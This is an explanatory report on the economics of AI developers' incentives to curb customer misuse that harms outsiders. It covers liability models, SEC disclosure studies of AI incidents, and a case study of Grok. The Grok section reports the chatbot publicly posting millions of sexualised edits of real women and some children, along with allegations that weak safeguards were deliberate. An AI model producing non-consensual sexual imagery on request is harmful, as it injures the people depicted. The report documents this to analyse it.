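# When customers misuse AI models and outsiders bear the harm: what developers gain, lose and do

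## Why a developer can profit from uses that harm outsiders

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to AI models, which can write and translate text, produce computer code, and generate images, voices and video. Most customers want help with ordinary work. A few use the models to defraud people, make sexual pictures of people without their consent, spread propaganda from fake accounts, or get help with weapons. The people they hurt have usually bought nothing from the developer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Economists have long studied how much railways and factories will spend, or give up in sales, to prevent harm to outsiders, and most of their tools also apply to AI developers.

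Suppose a man pays $20 a month for a chatbot. He has it invent a young woman who works in finance, write her flirtatious messages in fluent English, and draw a screenshot of a trading account that has doubled in value. A stranger reads the messages, wires $5,000 and never gets it back. That money covers both the developer's $20 and the subscriber's profit, though the stranger took no part in the sale of the chatbot.

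Real cases look much like this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, translate messages to their targets and generate images of forged passports and legal notices. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its members wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify those losses. OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp and banned the accounts, but it did not say whether the network had paid for them, or how much. Another group used ChatGPT for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and likely defrauded hundreds of them a month, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by Claims Journal (2026).

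*Misuse* means using a model to harm someone on purpose, or using it in a way that breaks the developer's rules and harms someone. The stranger is a *third party*, or outsider, meaning someone harmed by a use of the model who is neither its developer nor the customer using it. The lost $5,000 is an *externality*, a cost that an activity puts on people outside the transaction. Some of that cost may reach the developer as damages, fines, lost business or lost partners, and that part is the *returned cost*. Returned cost may not compensate the stranger, because a fine goes to the state and a lost subscription goes to a rival.

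The main reason to consider making the developer pay for a scam's harm, and not only the scammer, is that a scammer working abroad under a false name is *judgment-proof*. The threat of damages does not deter him because nobody can find him or he cannot pay.

A developer that acts against misuse can go wrong in two ways. Its safeguards may block a legitimate request or customer, which is a *false refusal*. Or the misuse may move to another tool, which is *displacement*. Displacement is a practical concern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned users who appeared to be working with several companies' models already.

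### Hua and Spier's model

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that has both harmful and safe customers. The economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier had social networks and online marketplaces in mind, but their model closely fits the misuse of AI models. Harmful customers gain more from each use than safe customers do, but they also do more damage, and the damage exceeds their gain. The platform cannot tell the two apart without paying to check. In the basic version, the victims have no chance to refuse, so they are in effect bystanders, and Hua and Spier note that the analysis would be the same if the victims were society at large.

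The platform's profit is

(1−e)λ(p − θ_b·w_p) + (1−λ)(p − θ_g·w_p) − c(e)

where

- λ is the share of customers who are harmful, and 1−λ the share who are safe;
- p is the price each customer pays (per interaction in the paper, though a flat membership fee gives the same results);
- θ_b and θ_g are the probabilities that a harmful and a safe customer cause harm;
- w_p is what the platform pays when harm occurs. Hua and Spier mean court damages, but any returned cost fits;
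- e is the effort spent on checking, which is also the probability of catching a harmful customer;
- c(e) is the cost of that effort. The first bit of checking costs almost nothing, and each further bit costs more.

The platform catches and blocks a share e of the harmful customers, so (1−e)λ remain. Each of these pays the price and costs the platform θ_b·w_p on average. Safe customers pay the same price and cost the platform less.

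Now let the platform check slightly harder. It loses λ(p − θ_b·w_p), its profit on the harmful customers it newly blocks, and it pays c′(e) for the extra effort. At the most profitable level these balance:

c′(e) = λ(θ_b·w_p − p)

Checking is profitable for the platform only if the expected payment per harmful customer, θ_b·w_p, exceeds the price p. If it is smaller, the right-hand side is negative and no amount of checking satisfies the equation. The platform then does best with no checking, because every harmful customer is profitable. The size of the harm, which Hua and Spier call d, does not appear in the condition, so the platform has the same incentive to check for a ruinous fraud as for a trivial one if it pays for neither.

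For society as a whole the best effort satisfies a different equation:

c′(e) = λ(θ_b·d − α_b)

The platform weighs the part of the harm's cost that comes back to it against the price the customer pays, whereas society should weigh the whole harm against the harmful customer's whole gain from the use, α_b. With no liability, the platform makes no effort, even though some effort would be best for society.

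### Could a higher price do the job instead?

Raising the price is cheaper than checking, if it works. Whether it works depends on which customers leave first.

Suppose safe and harmful customers gain α_g and α_b from access, cause harm with probabilities θ_g and θ_b, and must themselves pay damages w_s when they cause harm. Hua and Spier find a threshold for w_s, equal to (α_b − α_g)/(θ_b − θ_g). Above it, harmful customers expect to pay so much in damages that access is worth less to them than to safe customers, so a high enough price shuts them out while the safe ones stay. Below it, access is worth more to harmful customers, so any price that drove them off would drive off the safe customers first, and the developer can screen out harmful customers only by checking.

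A professional scammer is well below the threshold. He expects to pay no damages, and he would buy a subscription that brings in thousands of dollars whether it cost $20 or $200. But a casual misuser, such as somebody who wants one cruel picture for a joke, may value the tool less than an ordinary subscriber does (a case outside Hua and Spier's assumptions), and almost any charge would deter him. Charging also tends to leave a payment record, which makes a customer easier to find and so raises w_s.

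Even above the threshold, a platform may prefer a low price that lets everyone in. It will raise the price only if the money it could make from harmful customers is less than the extra it could charge safe ones. Where abusers are rare, raising the price is an easy choice, so an AI developer would probably be glad to price them out, but it mostly can't.

### Too much checking, and whether a criminal's gain counts

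Hua and Spier show that a platform can check its customers too much if it must pay for all the harm they don't pay for. When it blocks a harmful customer, it loses only the price, and it ignores the customer's loss, which is whatever the service was worth to him above that price. When customers are wholly judgment-proof, the right payment for each harm is d − (α_b − α_g)/θ_b, which is less than the full harm d.

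This argument holds only if the harmful customer's gain counts as a gain to society. Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime counted offenders' gains this way, since Becker saw crime as one more externality. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), Stigler asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) reviews the debate that followed. David Friedman replied to Stigler's side that economists who begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving have assumed the conclusion they set out to reach. Steven Shavell took a middle position, that society gives little credit to the benefit an offender gets from enjoying the victim's suffering. This would apply to someone who makes a sexual deepfake to humiliate another person.

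Miceli favours counting the offender's gains, arguing that who counts as offender and who as victim depends on how the law first assigned rights. This argument is somewhat persuasive for civil disobedience, Miceli's example, but hardly at all for a romance scam.

Miceli reports that most writers in this literature think the choice of whether to count an offender's gain affects only how much deterrence society should want. For fraud, that effect is large. A scammer who takes $5,000 gains about $5,000, so if his gain counts, the net harm is close to zero apart from the victim's distress and everyone's wasted effort. Counting the gain is therefore a poor guide to fraud, because it leaves hardly any reason to stop him. If the gain is excluded, the optimal level of effort satisfies c′(e) = λθ_b·d. Hua and Spier's platform always falls short of that level, even under full liability, because the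 price it gives up slightly weakens its incentive.

False refusals are a better reason to worry about too much checking. Stigler made the corresponding point that a police agency could catch most of the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on abuse in online social networks, observes that a network with no users would have no abuse. It treats anti-abuse work as minimising abuse within a budget of costs, which include losing users because of enforcement.

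When Hua and Spier add false refusals to their model, the platform checks customers less because checking now loses it some good ones too, and the best level of liability stays the same or rises. But in their model, safe customers pay exactly what the service is worth to them, so they lose nothing when they are wrongly blocked. Real subscribers often value a service at several times what they pay, so they do lose when this happens. A developer under heavy liability would ignore that loss, just as it otherwise ignores the victim's.

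### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has one million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. One thousand of them misuse the model, and each does $5,000 of harm a year to outsiders. Together, these abusers bring in $240,000 of revenue a year and do $5 million of harm.

Suppose a free safeguard blocks all thousand abusers and nobody else. The developer gives up $240,000 and prevents $5 million in harm to outsiders, so blocking is profitable only if that harm would have cost the developer more than 4.8% of the $5 million. If it would have cost the developer 3%, or $150,000, the developer is $90,000 better off not blocking them, and outsiders are $5 million worse off.

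No safeguard is that accurate. If it also removes 0.1% of the other 999,000 subscribers, the developer loses another 999 people and $239,760, and the break-even share doubles to about 9.6%. About half of the people removed have done nothing wrong, even with an error rate of only one in a thousand, because abusers also make up only one in a thousand subscribers.

| Safeguard | Developer gives up | Harm stopped | Share of harm that must return |
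|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all abusers and nobody else | $240,000 | $5 million | 4.8% |
| Removes all abusers and 0.1% of others | $479,760 | $5 million | 9.6% |
| Removes half the abusers and 0.1% of others | $359,760 | $2.5 million | 14.4% |
| Removes all abusers and 0.1% of others, and costs $1 million a year to run | $1,479,760 | $5 million | 29.6% |
| Removes all abusers and 1% of others | $2,637,600 | $5 million | 52.8% |

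Lost profit matters more here than lost revenue. If computing costs $120 a year per subscriber, the developer gives up half as much with each customer, and the share of the harm it must bear for a safeguard to break even falls from 9.6% to 4.8%. Harm per abuser matters even more. At $50,000 per abuser, a perfect safeguard breaks even when the developer bears less than half a percent of the harm. At $500, that share rises to 48%, so the developer has less financial reason to prevent misuse that does a little harm to each of many people.

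Whether a safeguard benefits society can depend entirely on whether criminals' gains count as social gains. Suppose an ordinary subscriber gets $600 of value a year. The safeguard in the second row wrongly removes 999 of them, which costs about $600,000, far less than the $5 million of harm it prevents. But if the abusers are scammers who each keep $4,500 of the $5,000 they take, and that money counts as a social gain, the net harm prevented falls to $500,000 and the safeguard is no longer worth having.

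Displacement also weakens the case for the safeguard. If four in five of the removed abusers switch to another company's model, the safeguard prevents only $1 million of harm. The developer still saves the same amount, because any lawsuits will now go to the other company. A developer can therefore have a good commercial reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly shifts the harm to another company's model.

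### How the cost comes back

Six routes can bring some of the harm back to the developer:

- Courts may order it to pay the victim. How often they will depends on tort law and on immunities such as Section 230, the US statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The victim must also find out which model the scammer used, and then afford a lawyer.
- Regulators may fine it or force changes to the product.
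- Payment companies and app stores may refuse to deal with it.
- Business customers may leave, or pay less, if the model's name becomes an embarrassment.
- Staff may quit, or decline to join.
- A bad reputation may put off ordinary subscribers and investors and make politicians less friendly.

Of these, only court damages are supposed to match the harm. The rest depend heavily on who notices the misuse. An app store, for instance, does not charge the developer for each victim. Suppose half of the $240 million of sales in the example passes through one store, and a scandal would get the developer removed for a month. The removal would cost $10 million. A 5% yearly chance of removal is an expected loss of $500,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of the safeguard in the second row. The $5 million of harm to outsiders does not enter the calculation. A developer can therefore have ample reason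 to act on misuse that makes the news but almost none to act on larger frauds that get less attention. Developers name many of these risks in their securities filings, but that does not mean anyone has measured what the risks would cost.

### Whether it is enough

Several recent works hold that too little of the cost of harm comes back to the developer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that private incentives favour speed and that the market undervalues verification. It recommends liability and compulsory financial guarantees so that companies deploying AI bear the expected cost of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model's provider and the business deploying it can agree by contract who bears a loss, but the person harmed has no part in that agreement.

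*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, by AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that some customers of any widely sold product will certainly misuse it. Only the maker can prevent misuse across all customers, so the maker should pay for the resulting harm, including harm from deepfakes. If the product does more good than harm, the maker can raise its price and keep selling it. Commenters replied that a designer can add a guard once to protect against careless users, but malicious users will look for a way around it. They also thought that the victim or the culprit could often prevent the harm more easily. These objections are fair for guns and backpacks but weaker for a hosted chatbot, because its developer can see the conversations, change the safeguards within a week and close the account.

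There is also a long tradition of trusting markets with product safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), writing about harm to a firm's own customers, judged that product liability is often not worth its legal costs where market forces and regulation are strong. In Hua and Spier's version for online shops, platform liability is unnecessary when buyers can see how carefully the platform checks and take the whole harm into account, because they then pay more for safety. When the harm falls on other people, however, buyers ignore it and the bystander results still hold.

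*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the best recent argument that markets supply much of developers' incentive to invest in safety. It models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that offer its chatbot to their customers. When the chatbot misbehaves, the agency bears the fine or the embarrassment, and the developer bears nothing directly. The developer still invests in safety because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

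The order of moves is as follows. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, measured in data points, n. It bargains with each business over a fee. Each business then adds safety training of its own, k, and they compete for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for falling short of one. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general training carries over to a particular business, and β how quickly accidents fall as training data grows.

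Tsoy finds that competition pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may spend too little. With flat fees, its bargaining power determines how much of the value of its safety work it captures, so a developer with half the bargaining power acts as though safety were worth half as much. But one improvement to the model helps every business that uses it, so the developer earns more from the improvement when there are more businesses. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes only the fee, since the developer passes the cost on. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it may lower safety spending by making the trade less profitable.

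Tsoy lists malicious use among the risks of AI, but the market pressure in the model comes from customers who dislike accidents, so it may apply only partly to misuse. A scammer is a customer who wants to commit fraud, and he will not pay extra for a model that refuses to help him. The pressure has to come from other customers, and they will pay to stop his fraud only to the extent that it costs them something, by damaging their brand or drawing a regulator's attention. This is returned cost again, reaching the developer through its business customers. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix adds it and finds, surprisingly, that the best level of safety spending can go down, because less safety means higher costs, lower sales and therefore fewer accidents.

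Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where the developer itself becomes judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it is liable for. A company worth $100 billion that might contribute to $1 trillion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, however strict the law. The prospect of losing $100 billion is still reason enough to refuse an obvious request for help with a pathogen, since refusing loses almost no sales. But the company has too little financial reason to adopt a safeguard that costs more than a tenth of the expected harm it prevents, even when the safeguard would be well worth the money to everyone else.

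## What companies tell investors about harm to other people

Developers don't publish what misuse costs them, but the disclosures required by US securities law give an indirect view. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A scam that empties a pensioner's savings account is material only if it might hurt the company enough, for example through a large fine or the loss of many customers.

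In 2026, while preparing to list its shares, SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok chatbot, warned investors that official inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could cost it access to markets (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). The images had already hurt the people in them, but they mattered to investors because SpaceX might lose sales.

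Some scholars see no need for companies to report harm to others separately, because they expect that harm to cost the company money sooner or later through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. If they are right, a company's list of its own risks should also cover most of the harm it does to other people. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI in *Whose Risks Count?*.

### Matching incidents to filings

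They combined three public databases of harm involving AI, which draw largely on news reports, and merged duplicate entries to get 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They then collected 18,229 filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. A smaller model recoded a sample, and a human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages. The human and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

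For each incident, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had already warned of that type of risk in its latest annual report or a later quarterly report, and whether it did so in its next report or reported the incident itself. An incident is *undisclosed* if the company did none of these.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated a message telling a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content" from AI, so this incident counts as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. This incident counts as undisclosed because Alphabet did not warn investors about that type of harm before or after it happened.

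Only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents could go through both checks. Another 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. Half of the 1,901, or 950, are undisclosed. Companies warned of the risk both before and after 845 of the incidents, and only afterwards for 99. The undisclosed share varies widely with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share undisclosed |
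|---|---|
| System failures: the AI makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 30–42% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation of particular people, including sexual deepfakes | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 97% |
| General damage to the information people rely on | 100% |
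| All matched incidents | 50% |

### Why disinformation is almost absent

System failures tend to hurt the company that sells the system. When a car's driver-assistance software causes a crash, the maker may face a recall and a lawsuit, and some buyers will go elsewhere. Tesla had warned investors of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. Disinformation, by contrast, harms the public and rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. Allmendinger and colleagues group it with damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power as "social system harms". Companies had not warned investors of the relevant risk before 98% of the 169 incidents in this group.

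This is what the incentive model would predict for harm that costs the company nothing, and the contrast holds up under some checks. Companies warned beforehand of 1% of the social harms, whereas they would have warned of about 29% if they had listed risks at random. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures and before none of its social harms.

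However, the size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of social harms fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about cyberattacks then also counted as a warning about disinformation. The share for system failures stayed at 33%. The distinction between the two groups is also slightly unclear. Under the coding rules, a political deepfake from an unidentified source counts as false information, which belongs with the system failures.

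British companies seem to mention the subject more often than American ones. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports of UK-listed companies. About 10% of the 2025 reports warned of AI-generated misinformation or deepfakes. In the American data, at most 2% of companies had disclosed disinformation and surveillance as a risk. The comparison is rough, because the two studies define their categories differently and the model's risk labels often differed from a human coder's. But it is a reason not to treat 97% as a precise measure of how little companies care.

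### Fraud and cyberattacks

Allmendinger and colleagues expected companies to disclose fraud more often than they did. They attribute the 42% figure to who bears the loss. In most of these incidents, a user or an outside fraudster misused the AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The harm fell on the people deceived and rarely reached the company, partly because Section 230 gives platforms immunity. Disclosure also tended to come late. Companies that had not warned of fraud before an incident did so in their next filing 25% of the time, compared with 9% for all kinds of harm. The researchers conclude that companies add the warning once they come under pressure.

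The explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Companies disclose fraud more often than the average incident and more often than privacy breaches, even though victims of privacy violations in the EU have a legal right to claim compensation. If companies disclosed harms strictly in proportion to the consequences they faced themselves, they should disclose privacy breaches more often than fraud. Timing may explain some of this. Companies disclosed far more in recent years, so if most of the deepfake scams are also recent, fraud would have a high disclosure rate regardless of what it cost the companies.

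The samples are also small. Fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation together make up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8%, or about 150, of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match. Disinformation and surveillance account for 64 of these, which leaves roughly 90 for fraud and cyberattacks. The 25% for late disclosure must therefore be based on at most about a dozen incidents.

Companies that disclose a risk of cyberattacks and weapons may also be warning about attacks on themselves. In April 2026, Meta told investors that cyberattacks were growing more sophisticated, partly because attackers were using generative AI. The passage is about threats to Meta's own systems and data, yet under the coding rules it counts as disclosing the risk of cyberattacks and weapons. If somebody then used Meta's AI to break into a hospital, that incident would count as disclosed. Only one company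 had disclosed this type of risk at the end of 2022, and 45% had by the third quarter of 2026. Much of that increase could come from companies' fear of being hacked, which gives them a reason to buy better security but little reason to stop their customers from hacking others. The British companies that Jaworski and Sutton studied also commonly mentioned AI-enabled phishing and fraud in the cybersecurity sections of their reports.

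A direct comparison of misuse with intended use would help, but Allmendinger and colleagues report no separate results for the two. The coders recorded for every incident whether the harm came from misuse or from the use the provider intended, and who was responsible for any misuse. The data have been released, so someone else could make the comparison.

### The fall from 68% to 26%

The undisclosed share fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of the drop seems to come from companies adopting similar warnings at about the same time, though some of it may reflect that harming people with AI has become much more expensive for companies.

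Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company first warned of a type of risk. Of these first warnings, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024 alone. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Disclosure of incidents involving disinformation and the other social harms has barely improved, with 96% of those since 2024 still undisclosed.

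Many of the warnings are also general. The researchers checked a sample of 94 incidents where the company had warned of the risk both before and after the incident. In 89 of them the warning described what had happened, but by the main model's count 43 of those warnings did so only in general terms. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as describing its Bing chatbot making things up. Earlier research found similar vagueness across the stock market. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined over 30,000 American filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, often without details of what the company was doing about it. In Jaworski and Sutton's British reports for 2025, 41% mentioned AI as a risk, but only about 4% did so in a way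 they judged substantive.

The figure is much lower when the test is stricter and asks whether companies told investors about the incident itself. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked filings from the twelve months after each of 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies. Companies identified the incident in four cases and mentioned only a related legal matter in three more. Most of these seven cases involved a large loss or a legal dispute. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million from closing its algorithmic home-buying business. None of the seven was among the 14 incidents in which the company had only hosted somebody else's content or activity, the situation closest to misuse.

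### What silence can and cannot show

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company kept quiet about, because they observed only disclosures. Companies can keep quiet fairly safely because investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main US rule against securities fraud, although the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose.

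The cost may also be too small to matter to investors in a very large company. Amazon had a relevant warning in place for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, even though many of those incidents injured the company's own workers or let down its own users. A harm that is missing from the filings can still give a company good reason to act. A company with $300 billion in sales could reasonably leave a $50 million loss out of its filings, but it should still buy a $10 million safeguard that prevents the loss, because the safeguard costs less than the loss whatever the company's size.

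A warning also doesn't show that the company expects to pay much. Including one costs little, and leaving out a risk that has already come true can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about misuse of its users' data. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has complained that companies list "nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that he is considering ways to narrow these disclosures. If he succeeds, the undisclosed share could rise again even if the cost of misuse doesn't change.

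The companies most relevant to chatbot misuse are largely missing from the data. OpenAI had not sold shares to the public, so it had no investor filings to examine, yet the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next. The records name no company or person behind the AI in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of fraud, cyberattack or disinformation. This gap may be more useful for understanding incentives than any of the disclosure rates, because victims can't sue a developer without knowing who it is.

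Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including the use of AI models to build deadly weapons, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warns there that inadequate safety measures could lead to regulatory intervention and damage its reputation and business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is also partly a sales document. After a close reading, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was downplaying how much it would give up for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A month before the prospectus, Anthropic had described actual misuse of its models in a separate, voluntary report, which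 covered spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups, according to WDBO.

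## Grok's image editor: from open access to a paywall to a block

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The same owner therefore runs the model that alters photographs and the network where the results spread, and sells subscriptions to both. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make sexual pictures of real women and of children. Because Grok posted many of these pictures publicly, people outside the company could count them. X began charging for part of the tool, and less than a week later it blocked some uses for everyone.

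### How the editor reached the social network

xAI was already offering sexual content as a feature. Grok Imagine, its tool for generating and editing images and video, had a "Spicy" mode that turned AI-generated images into sexualised clips. Fifteen groups had asked enforcement agencies to investigate the tool in August 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). At that point it was part of a standalone app, and using photographs of real people took some extra effort.

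In late 2025, X added the editing tools to its social network. Users could now turn a picture somebody else had posted into a sexual one and share it in the same place (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). One way to do this was to tag Grok's account in a reply, and Grok would then post the altered picture publicly.

Before Grok's image editor, people could already turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual or naked image, which is called *nudification*, but they had to go looking for a tool. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, has studied the images that Grok made. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that earlier nudification tools had never been as widely distributed or as easy to use as Grok.

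Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Some of the women in the pictures were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others appeared to be ordinary X users.

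Those women were outsiders in this report's sense because they had no part in the request. But many of them also used X and could close their accounts, which gave X a little more reason to protect them than a chatbot company has to protect a stranger who loses money to a scam.

### What happened inside xAI beforehand

CNN reported that Musk expressed frustration with Grok Imagine's guardrails at a company meeting in the weeks before the surge. Three members of xAI's safety team, including the head of product safety, left during the same period. Their departures may have been unrelated to Musk's complaint, but they meant xAI had fewer safety staff to handle the surge.

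Virginia, which sued in November 2026, makes a stronger claim. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." The state alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart, while other chatbot companies worried that people would use their products to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults.

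No court has ruled on this claim, but its commercial logic is believable. The complaint calls Grok a "lagging product", and a company behind its rivals can gain users by offering what they refuse to offer. It also has fewer cautious business customers to lose.

### How many images?

Two groups estimated how much of Grok's public output was sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
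|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, all from 1–7 January | 20,000, at random |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
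| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two totals for all images are fairly close, given that the Center's period is two days longer. The shares differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Times wanted a conservative figure and left out men. The Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual.

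The Center's estimate for children comes from far fewer pictures than its estimate of three million sexualised images overall. Conger and colleagues report that the Center found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in its sample of 20,000, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images in all, according to details reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so chance hardly affects the estimate of three million.

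Neither estimate measures consent. heise online's *Analyses* describes both totals as counts of deepfakes, but some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who asked for an edit of their own photograph. So the number of people harmed is lower than the number of images, by an unknown amount. Even if only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 pictures in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those took years to collect, though videos and still images aren't directly comparable.

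Around that time, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to The Jerusalem Post. His statement doesn't directly contradict the Center's count, because he was talking about nudity and the Center counted sexualised images, which include children in underwear or swimwear.

### The paywall

Between Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January, Grok's account began telling people who didn't pay for X that only subscribers could generate and edit images. A subscription cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

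The charge applied only to tagging Grok in a public post. Any user could still press the "edit image" button that X showed on uploaded pictures. Grok's own website and app still generated images and video for free. CNN reported all of this at the time, and 404 Media called the paywall "pretty leaky".

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images Grok posted fell "significantly", but they give no figure, and their published count stops on 8 January, the day the paywall began to appear. Even an exact figure would probably overstate how much misuse fell, because people who switched to the free app could make the same pictures without being counted. The same company runs both products, so X could have prevented this switching by restricting both.

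The paywall also stopped non-subscribers from making harmless edits as well as sexual ones. About 35% of the images in the Center's sample were not sexual. If the paywall reduced every kind of image equally, about a third of the images it prevented were probably harmless, while subscribers could still request sexual ones.

A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that X had merely turned a feature for making unlawful images "into a premium service". In a headline, 404 Media described the change as an attempt to "monetize" the abuse. X argued that limiting the feature to paying users made them accountable. Both descriptions could be correct. A charge deters some casual misusers, and the payment details of those who remain can help to identify them.

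But a payment record makes a customer accountable only if the company passes it to someone who will act on it. Evidence from Oregon, which sued on the same day as Virginia, suggests that xAI's reports of abuse often lacked information that investigators needed. From 2025 onwards, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for such reports, but fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

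The paywall also slightly weakened the company's incentive to check for harmful users. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform gains from checking its customers only if a harmful customer is expected to cost it more than he pays. A free user pays nothing directly, though he adds to the traffic that X sells to advertisers. If he subscribes for $8 a month, the company loses that fee by blocking him. Charging for a harmful use without checking it reduces the number of harmful users but makes each remaining one more valuable to the company.

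### The block and how well it worked

On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to subscribers too. X also said it was removing sexual images of children and non-consensual nudity from the network.

This restriction was much better aimed than the paywall because it depended on the requested picture, not on who was paying. xAI was still interested in sexual content. Musk wrote the same day that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as R-rated films do in the United States, with different rules in other regions. The system therefore had to tell real people from invented ones, which should be fairly easy when a user starts with a photograph of someone and harder when the user describes a person in words.

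The block partly worked in early tests. A week later, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok was mostly ignoring requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block also did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people after 14 January.

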